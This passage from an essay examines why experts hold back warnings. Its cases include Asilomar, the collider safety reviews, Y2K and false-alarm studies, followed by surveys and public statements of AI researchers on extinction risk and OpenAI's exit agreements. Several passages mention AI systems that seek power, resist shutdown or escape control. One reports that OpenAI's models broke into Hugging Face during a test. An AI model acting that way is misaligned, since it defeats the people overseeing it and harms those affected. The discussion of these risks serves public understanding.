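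In April 1974 he met a small group of scientists at MIT, and they wrote an open letter that *Science* published on 26 July. They asked colleagues to halt two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had assessed the hazards. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts that many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the research under strict rules.

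The feared epidemics never came, and regulators gradually relaxed the rules. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes Berg as saying in 2007 that he and his colleagues had "overestimated the risks", but that without data they had been sensible to be prudent. In 2015 he said that the committee had actually believed there was "probably" little or no risk, though nobody could say the risk was zero.

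These statements don't fit together very well, since people who saw little or no risk can't have overestimated it by much. Hindsight bias may partly explain this. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen. When later asked to recall their predictions, people remembered giving lower odds to events that didn't happen than they had actually given. By 2015 Berg had seen forty years of safe experiments, and he may have remembered being calmer than he had been.

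The biologists went ahead with their warning although many of their peers disagreed. Signing together helped, because nobody had to go first. They were also asking for a halt to work that some of them wanted to do, which made it harder to accuse them of seeking attention. The public row that followed was hard on Berg, and Distillations, a history of science magazine, describes him as worried that biologists would lose their chance to study human genetics. But being wrong didn't ruin him, and he won a Nobel Prize in 1980.

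### The collider reviews

Physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory published a safety review only after the press took an interest. In 1999 they were preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes atomic nuclei together. A letter in *Scientific American* suggested that the collider might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), he added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" of making strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but alarmed news stories multiplied.

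The laboratory's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they concluded that well-established physical laws firmly ruled out every proposed catastrophe. They also used a method that relied less on theory, calculating an upper limit on the chance of disaster from the Moon's survival under cosmic rays throughout its history. The limit ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion, depending on the assumptions. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a second group used the frequency of exploding stars to set a limit of 2 in 100 million.

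These figures are the largest risks the observations could not rule out, and the physicists thought the real risk was far smaller. Even so, another physicist, Adrian Kent, objected to the second group calling its limit "safe and stringent". With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and no regulator would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

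The collider has run since 2000 without harming anyone. Advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for dismissing black holes, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), but his conclusion still held because physicists found better support for it. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), on the larger collider near Geneva, relied on observations of stars and planets that such black holes would have destroyed if they were dangerous.

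The alarm therefore led physicists to build a stronger case that their machines were safe. But Wilczek had caused much of the trouble with one candid sentence about something he thought would not happen. A colleague who saw this might well leave such a sentence out of his next letter.

### The year-2000 problem

A danger that people avert can look like a false alarm. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have taken the year to be 1900. Throughout the 1990s, specialists warned that this could affect banks, power stations and hospitals. The US Commerce Department estimated that repairs cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people decided that the specialists had exaggerated.

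The Year 2000 bug was a real fault. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome before staff noticed in May 2000. But Italy and Russia spent much less on repairs and also had few serious failures. Defenders of the heavier spending reply that these countries depended less on computers and used software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. They are probably right that the repairs prevented much harm, though some of the money was surely wasted.

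A collection of disasters also makes experts look more timid than they are, because it omits the failures they averted by speaking up. In the example of 1,000 projects, suppose that 16 of the 196 doubts that seemed to come to nothing were correct, and that each time the expert spoke up and managers fixed the fault in time. Suppose also that she kept quiet about 12 of the 16 failures she foresaw that did happen. A historian who studied only disasters would conclude that she kept quiet about three-quarters of the dangers she recognised. Counting the 16 averted failures lowers the share to 12 of 32, or 38 per cent.

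### How many alarms are false

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner found only four false alarms among 88 cases that other writers had called over-regulation, although critics of regulation say that groundless scares are common. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, appeared in the European Environment Agency's 2013 report on early warnings. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted against a suspected danger and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the danger was not there.

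| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize.

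Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the criteria in the study on which the chapter was based could label a risk "real" without any demonstrated harm. For example, they could treat assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence of danger from dioxin. The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental regulation, complained in an article on the Cambridge Network site that "high confidence" was the authors' own judgment and that scares which led to no regulation could not count. Hansen and Tickner conceded that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

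The second complaint matters most here, because a warning can be false whether or not a regulator acts on it. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, but vaccination rates in Britain fell. Hansen and Tickner left this case out of their four false alarms because health agencies had kept recommending the vaccine. Counting all eleven unregulated alarms as false would also be wrong, since one of them concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

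Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with dangers that regulators missed. Their count of four false alarms in 88 cases doesn't support that conclusion, because the cases are a collection of alleged false alarms, not a sample of warnings. A list compiled by people with the opposite sympathies has the same weakness. *Forecasting global climate change* (2015) counts 26 environmental alarms over two centuries and judges all of them wrong.

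The swine flu case also shows that experts can come under pressure to join an alarm. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled that of 1918, and the government's advisers recommended vaccinating the whole country. One adviser proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed this. President Ford then consulted leading experts, who unanimously supported vaccination. Many of them later said he seemed to have already decided.

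Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of a rare nerve disease. The epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision to vaccinate was defensible, given what scientists knew and how many people a pandemic like the one in 1918 might have killed. The man who wanted to stockpile the vaccine had a better plan in hindsight, but distributing it after an outbreak had begun might have taken too long.

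### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

In January 2017 the Environment Agency issued its highest flood warnings for parts of England's east coast. Police tried to evacuate some communities and the army was on standby, but the flood did not come. *Friday 13th and the Long-Term Cost of False Alarms* (Muir-Wood, 2017) reports that the water off Lincolnshire stayed 1.2 metres below the level of a damaging surge in 2013. After a false alarm like this, residents may ignore the next warning.

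Tornado warnings offer a better test because American forecasters issue so many of them. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. They found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher and injuries 14 to 32 per cent higher.

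JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), from four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but residents thought they were more accurate. The actual false-alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they said they took shelter.

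Death counts are stronger evidence than people's accounts of their own behavior, so the first study deserves more weight. However, places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully measure. The studies suggest that false alarms do some damage but that people tolerate many of them when responding is easy. Sheltering from a tornado takes minutes, while evacuating a town or cancelling a dam is far more expensive and disruptive, and people may be less forgiving when such a response proves unnecessary. The studies are also limited evidence about an individual expert, who can't spread her mistakes over thousands of forecasts.

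Explanations may limit the damage from false alarms. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note from University College London, recommends stating the uncertainty in every warning and telling the public afterwards why a false alarm happened.

### Clarke and Eddy's criteria

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy try to help leaders pick out the warnings that deserve attention. They call people who give such warnings "Cassandras", after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. They propose looking at the warning, the expert who gives it, the people who must decide, and the critics.

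MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* describes a talk in which Clarke summarised the test for judging an expert who gives a warning. She should be a recognised authority in the field, argue from data, and have invited other experts to prove her wrong, with none succeeding. He also listed bad reasons for dismissing her. Decision-makers may demand that other experts agree first, or assume that something won't happen because it never has. Responsibility may be spread among so many people that nobody acts, or the remedy may offend the decision-maker's politics.

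These are sensible questions, but Clarke and Eddy took them largely from warnings that came true, such as those before Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, which is selection on the outcome again. Nobody can say how well the test works without checking how many mistaken experts had the same qualities. The flu specialists of 1976 were recognised authorities with data, and their warning was wrong. At Tacoma, Condron would have failed the test because he said he was not qualified, yet he was right to worry about the bridge's width.

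"Prove me wrong" is also a weak test when nobody has the evidence to settle the matter. At Thiokol, managers demanded proof that the seals would fail. Accepting every warning that nobody could disprove would have been just as unreasonable.

Clarke's own forecast in the talk illustrates the difficulty. He said the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. James Hansen's doubling rate, which most of his colleagues would have thought extreme, gives only about 1.3 metres from the ice sheets by 2075. Clarke is not a glaciologist, so by his own standard he was the wrong person to give that warning. He and Eddy also discuss people whose warnings nobody can check yet, including Yudkowsky, whose AI warnings some critics call false alarms.

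### When to keep a weak suspicion quiet

An expert with a weak suspicion can ask a colleague before she warns the public. In the example, one expert's doubt means a 7.5 per cent chance of failure. Suppose she consults a second expert who is equally good at spotting trouble and judges the project independently. If he also has doubts, the chance rises to 25 per cent; if he has none, it falls back to 2 per cent, the rate for all projects. She can therefore learn a lot with little effort by asking him privately, as long as he answers honestly and she doesn't reveal her own opinion first.

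Her next step should depend on the expense and harm of acting. If a precaution is sure to prevent a failure that has a 7.5 per cent chance of happening, it is worth taking whenever its expense and harm total less than 7.5 per cent of the loss the failure would cause. Delaying a shuttle launch by a day easily meets that standard. Vaccinating 200 million people might not, especially if the vaccine injures some of them.

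An expert can therefore reasonably keep a weak suspicion from the public while somebody competent checks it, provided there is time to finish the check and a public alarm would do real harm. Keeping it from the people who could check it is much harder to justify. If those people refuse to look, as NASA's managers did when they turned down Rocha's request for pictures, the expert loses her main reason for waiting to tell the public.

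She can also include the odds in her warning. An expert who says a dam has about a 1 in 13 chance of failing hasn't predicted that it will fail, so she needn't be embarrassed if it stands.

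## AI researchers: what they believe and what they say in public

Alan Turing warned in 1951 that people should expect "machines to take control", though he gave no probability. He called his lecture "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", so he evidently knew it would sound unorthodox. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design still cleverer ones. He thought people would then never need to invent anything else, as long as they could keep the machine under control.

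Few of the people who went on to build AI systems said anything like this in public. They may have hidden their fears, or they may have had none. In 2023, a reporter at the White House asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, and the press secretary laughed.

### A subject with a bad name

In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), the machine-learning researcher David Krueger asks why more experts were not speaking up. Before 2012 he knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist shutdown, but AI researchers did not seem worried, so he assumed they had good reasons. The students in Latané and Darley's waiting room reasoned in much the same way when they saw the people around them sitting calmly in the smoke.

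After ten years in the field, Krueger concluded that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical. AI had been through several rounds of excitement and disappointment. By 2012 most researchers had settled for narrow goals, such as driving a car, and had stopped asking what would happen if they built a machine as intelligent as a person. When outsiders raised the question, researchers dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves.

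Most of this describes people who saw no danger and so had no warning to withhold. But it also describes a penalty for speaking up, because a young researcher who came to agree with the outsiders would have known what colleagues said about such people.

Krueger was looking back, but he had said something similar while the field was still largely ignoring the subject. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed the risk of human extinction from AI at length. They attributed this partly to people having first met the idea in science fiction, and to sensational press coverage that put some academics off. They also wrote that research which might help prevent extinction usually helps with smaller problems too, and that researchers tended to explain it in terms of those problems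 because they wanted to be concrete. But an author who had the larger danger in mind and wrote only about the smaller one was softening a warning without her readers being able to tell.

They feared that too many unreasonable alarms might make people stop listening, or that the subject might divide political parties as climate change has. They cited Brysse and colleagues on climate scientists, and recommended checking whether AI researchers felt comfortable telling each other and the public what they thought.

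Some prominent figures in AI spoke about the danger despite the stigma. Yudkowsky and Soares remember getting puzzled looks in 2015, but the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also quotes Sam Altman, who wrote shortly before co-founding OpenAI that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer that the chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Yudkowsky and Soares guess that some executives mentioned the danger because ignoring it would have made them look stupid to some of their friends. Among academics, the same fear of embarrassment may have kept people quiet.

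Yoshua Bengio explains his own late start as a mistake about timing, without mentioning embarrassment. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes a TED talk in which he said that "we thought AI would happen in decades or centuries", but that it might be only a few years away. A scientist who thinks a danger is a century off has little reason to warn anyone. This explanation is comfortable for Bengio, since few people would blame him for failing to foresee how fast the technology would improve, but it is plausible because many of his colleagues revised their forecasts at about the same time.

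### What language researchers thought of one another

A survey can detect pluralistic ignorance among researchers if it asks them both what they think and what they expect their colleagues to say. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) did this for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The analysis covered 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of those eligible.

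Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree. Their guesses were badly wrong on several subjects.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| NLP researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
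| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |

The fourth row is a good example of pluralistic ignorance. Two-thirds of respondents had a low opinion of most work in their own field, but on average they thought fewer than half of their colleagues agreed. Michael and colleagues suggest that the critics may be less likely to say so in public.

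Thirty-six per cent of respondents agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The discussion of that result contains no mention of a gap between respondents' own views and their guesses about each other's views, although such gaps are noted for many other questions. Fifty-eight per cent said AGI should be a significant priority for the field, and respondents' guesses were close to the true split.

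This counts against pluralistic ignorance as the main reason researchers stayed quiet in 2022. A worried NLP researcher who believed that most colleagues disagreed with her was right, so she could feel alone without misjudging their views.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. Respondents chose their guesses from bands 20 percentage points wide, and people who have no idea tend to choose the middle band, so their guesses will look accurate on a question that splits the field roughly in half. The 36 per cent figure may also understate concern, because some respondents complained that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and said they would have agreed to something milder.

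No later survey seems to have repeated the exercise for catastrophic AI risk. The 2022 figures show what researchers in one branch of AI thought before the public had used a chatbot that could hold a conversation, and opinion has shifted a good deal since.

### Two letters in 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023. It asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 50,000 people signed within two months, though they may not all have feared for humanity's survival.

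For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, e-mailed 143 early signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. They heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Hardly any had signed because they hoped to get the pause, and most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

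The signatories signed the letter because they wanted AI development to slow down, or wanted regulators and the public to pay attention. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a firm that slows down alone may lose to its rivals.

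These signatories put their names to a stronger warning than they believed. Counting the names would therefore have overestimated how many experts feared extinction. The paper is coursework that nobody peer-reviewed, and signatories with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Even so, it shows that a signature on a long letter reveals little about what the person thinks.

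The Statement on AI Risk, which the non-profit Center for AI Safety published that May, largely avoided this problem by being one sentence long. It said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not LeCun.

The organisers wrote that people could find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took those risks seriously. They were thus trying to remove the penalty for speaking first by publishing all the names on the same day, as in the worked example where two experts sign together. Professors signed alongside the executives of rival companies, which gave the public less reason to dismiss the signatories as members of one circle.

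The statement was easy to sign because it contained no odds, no date and no request that anyone stop what they were doing. A researcher who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as honestly as one who put it at 90. It showed that eminent people were willing to mention extinction in public, but not how likely they thought it was.

### What researchers say anonymously

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts e-mailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, which left 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

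AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent because a minority gave much higher figures. Across the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a chance of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

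The median had been 5 per cent in 2023. Its doubling may reflect only a small change of opinion, because people asked for a probability tend to choose round numbers, and the median can jump from one to the next. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

Small changes of wording also produce big differences. Respondents gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close, and AI Impacts is not sure why they are 56 years apart. Given this inconsistency, the respondents' 10 per cent figure is better read as a rough indication of worry than as a measurement of the danger.

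Worried people may also have been more willing to reply. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to answer as the rest, their true share would be about 34 per cent rather than 51, which is still a large share. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

An entirely self-selected audience can have very different views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes 89 people who attended a Harvard event on the subject. Their average estimate of the risk was already 50.5 per cent before the event and rose to 56.9 per cent afterwards.

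Some alarming survey results concern much smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. For 18 of those risks, the experts gave more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. "Catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, so a bad enough cyberattack might qualify without killing anyone.

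In the AI Impacts survey, roughly 760 researchers gave odds of at least 10 per cent. Probably far fewer have published such an estimate under their own names. Some of the rest may keep quiet out of fear, but nobody had asked most of them before, and a specialist in image recognition may reasonably doubt that the public would learn much from her guess.

An anonymous survey lets researchers warn people without being the first to speak out. But this one took 21 months to reach the public, and much of the field had spoken out by then.

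### Unfamiliarity and disagreement

Many AI researchers do not think the danger is serious, so they are not holding back a warning. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, mostly academics. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction.) About a tenth of those he e-mailed replied, and he did not collect names.

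Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but a journalist could quote a researcher who holds both as either a worrier or a sceptic.

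Field also asked people how well they knew some basic terms from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew that term, 15 per cent thought that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

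Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. This conclusion fits Krueger's impression of his colleagues, but Field's figures support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation may also be weak evidence of cause, because around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary of their own subject and presumably chose it because they were worried.

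His survey also included a small test of whether learning more changes people's opinions. Respondents read a short passage, either a warning about AI or, in one case, an ordinary news article, and then answered the questions about risk again. Their opinions hardly moved. People can't learn much from five minutes of reading, but if sceptics had simply never met the arguments, a good summary should have had more effect.

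One sceptic wrote that neural networks, the technology behind current AI, would never produce AGI. Another objected to predicting the future by extending a trend line, since the same method would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. A third thought the real danger was slow damage to society, such as fake news and growing inequality. Only 27 per cent of respondents believed that existing methods could produce AGI. Some may have changed their minds since then. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that AI systems are now solving mathematical problems that had stood for decades.

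Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic, and Field cites him as putting the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero. Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain his view, because he has publicly debated instrumental convergence with people who take it seriously. His years running AI research at Meta may have given him professional reasons to play down the danger. But many of Field's respondents, who had nothing to gain from an anonymous answer, agreed with LeCun that people exaggerate the risk, so sincere doubt is evidently common among AI researchers.

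Fear of seeming alarmist can explain only part of AI researchers' silence. A field in which nearly half the experts think the danger is overstated will produce fewer warnings than one in which everyone is worried, even if nobody in either field is afraid to speak.

### Warnings as advertising

Other critics think AI experts warn too readily because warnings are profitable. Saying that a company's product might end the world implies that the product is very powerful, which appeals to investors. Warnings can also lead to regulations that a large company can afford and a small rival can't. Even Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that such talk brought in money in 2015.

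The usual example is GPT-2, a program that could continue any passage a user typed in. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. Headlines described it as too dangerous to release. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and complained that they could not check its results. Over the following months OpenAI released increasingly large versions. In August two computer-science graduates published a copy they had built themselves, and in November OpenAI released the original in full, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

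The critics were right in that GPT-2 now looks harmless beside the systems anybody can use. But OpenAI had worried about spam and fake news, not extinction, and had described these as possibilities. People who cite GPT-2 as a failed prediction of catastrophe are remembering the headlines. Like the biologists who halted their experiments in 1974, OpenAI was also trying out a precaution before it knew whether it needed one, and the delay lasted only nine months.

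OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is weak evidence of its motives, because a sincere company and one seeking publicity might both have done the same. OpenAI was not selling the model, so it gave up little, and it got worldwide attention. Withholding a product with paying customers is much better evidence that a company believes its own warning.

Individual researchers face the same suspicion. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Palisade admits that the twelve are not typical. It found them through its own contacts, and those who agreed to take part mostly had something to say.

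The anonymous surveys are the best evidence against the charge of hype. Nobody becomes famous or raises money by giving a high number on a confidential form, and most of the people AI Impacts surveyed probably did not work for the companies that would profit. Hype can't easily explain their median estimate of 10 per cent, unless the publicity had influenced them too. It may well explain how often executives mention extinction and the tone they use.

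If people suspect that AI companies issue warnings to advertise their products, a sincerely frightened employee is in the position of Morris's honest adviser. She has another reason to stay silent, because she would sound like a salesman as well as an alarmist.

### Which way the incentive runs in 2026

For most of the two years before September 2026, people who expected an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument, and attention had shifted to AI's effect on the economy, according to a Bloomberg analysis published in Greek by Insider.gr. Then in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning.

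Other researchers backed him almost at once. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic and was staying there, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was "not an unreasonable estimate".

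Others gave higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

None of these figures is below the anonymous median of 2024, so the researchers who gave a number in public do not appear to have understated it. The comparison is loose, because the most worried people are the most likely to speak publicly. Hubinger and Hinton also gave figures for extinction within a decade, and Williams within three years, while AI Impacts set no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but lose control of their future. Their estimates might have been even higher under that broader definition.

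In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have heard such conversations, but he named nobody and had just left in protest. Hubinger's reply confirms that some people at Anthropic are sincerely afraid, but not that their superiors say one thing to reporters and another to colleagues.

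In 2026, a researcher who wants to state a probability has more incentive to speak than to stay silent. Coxon's post had more than 24 million views within two days. Anyone who repeats his warning now joins a long list that includes a Nobel laureate, so she is like the tenth expert to warn in the worked example, rather than the first. She may not even be in a minority. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

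Researchers still find it much harder to say that their own employer should stop. Irving, who no longer works for an AI company, told Reuters that these companies exaggerate how much they need to coordinate, and that each could simply stop on its own. Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, told Palisade that the chance of extinction was at least 10 per cent, which he found absurdly high. He stays because he believes his work reduces the danger. He may be right, but this answer also lets him give his estimate and keep his job.

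Researchers who think the danger is tiny may now be the ones who hesitate to speak, at least at companies whose leaders talk about extinction. LeCun has never seemed inhibited, but he is famous. A new version of the 2022 survey could show whether less prominent sceptics underestimate how many researchers share their view.

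## Employees of AI companies: contracts, resignations and open letters

A researcher who publishes her estimate of extinction risk may lose the respect of some colleagues. If she says her own employer is being reckless, she can also lose her job and a lot of money. Until May 2024, people who had left OpenAI could also lose money for saying this about the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn in instalments. Once an instalment has "vested", employees can normally keep it even if they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported that OpenAI had departing staff promise never to criticise it. The agreement also barred them from admitting that it existed. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2024), anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose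 all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

That last condition made the silence hard to detect. If a former safety researcher never mentioned OpenAI, outsiders could not tell whether she had no complaints or had signed away her right to voice them, and she was not free to explain. Former colleagues could not safely discuss this with each other either, so each might have assumed that the others were content. The students in the smoke-filled room misread each other because they were all trying to look calm, but a secret contract can cause the same mistake among people who are not trying to hide anything.

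OpenAI had used these agreements since at least 2019, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and told Piper about them. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI later backed down, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused, so his refusal is better evidence of what he believed than an interview would be.

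Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The threat may still have done harm even if OpenAI never carried it out, because the company would have had no reason to punish people who signed and kept quiet.

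On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and would not enforce their promises not to criticise the company. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that this released a majority of past employees. *OpenAI Fallout*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that nobody could easily check whether the rest were free, because anyone still bound by the agreement could not say so.

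Like the reliance clause that discouraged Convair from reporting the DC-10's faults, the exit agreement made a warning expensive whether or not it was true. But it applied only to people who were leaving. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*, Kokotajlo describes a different pressure on those who stayed. He speaks of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and says the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing say in what it published. By his count, about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He was a critic describing a company he had left, and he named no paper that OpenAI had blocked. If he was right, though, releasing former employees from their contracts did not ease the pressure on current staff, who knew most about the latest systems.

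### Leaving in order to speak

When Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in May 2023, he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words affected the company. He added that Google had behaved very responsibly. He was 75 and had other reasons to retire. He had only recently come to think that machines might soon outdo people, so he had not been hiding an alarming opinion for years.

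Hinton did not say that Google had threatened him. A considerate employee may soften her criticism only because a newspaper will print her employer's name beside it, and laws against retaliation don't address that. Resigning helps, but it is far easier for someone with Hinton's reputation and savings than for a 27-year-old researcher with a mortgage. It also makes a well-informed critic less useful to outsiders, because her knowledge of the company's systems soon goes out of date.

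### The "Right to Warn" letter

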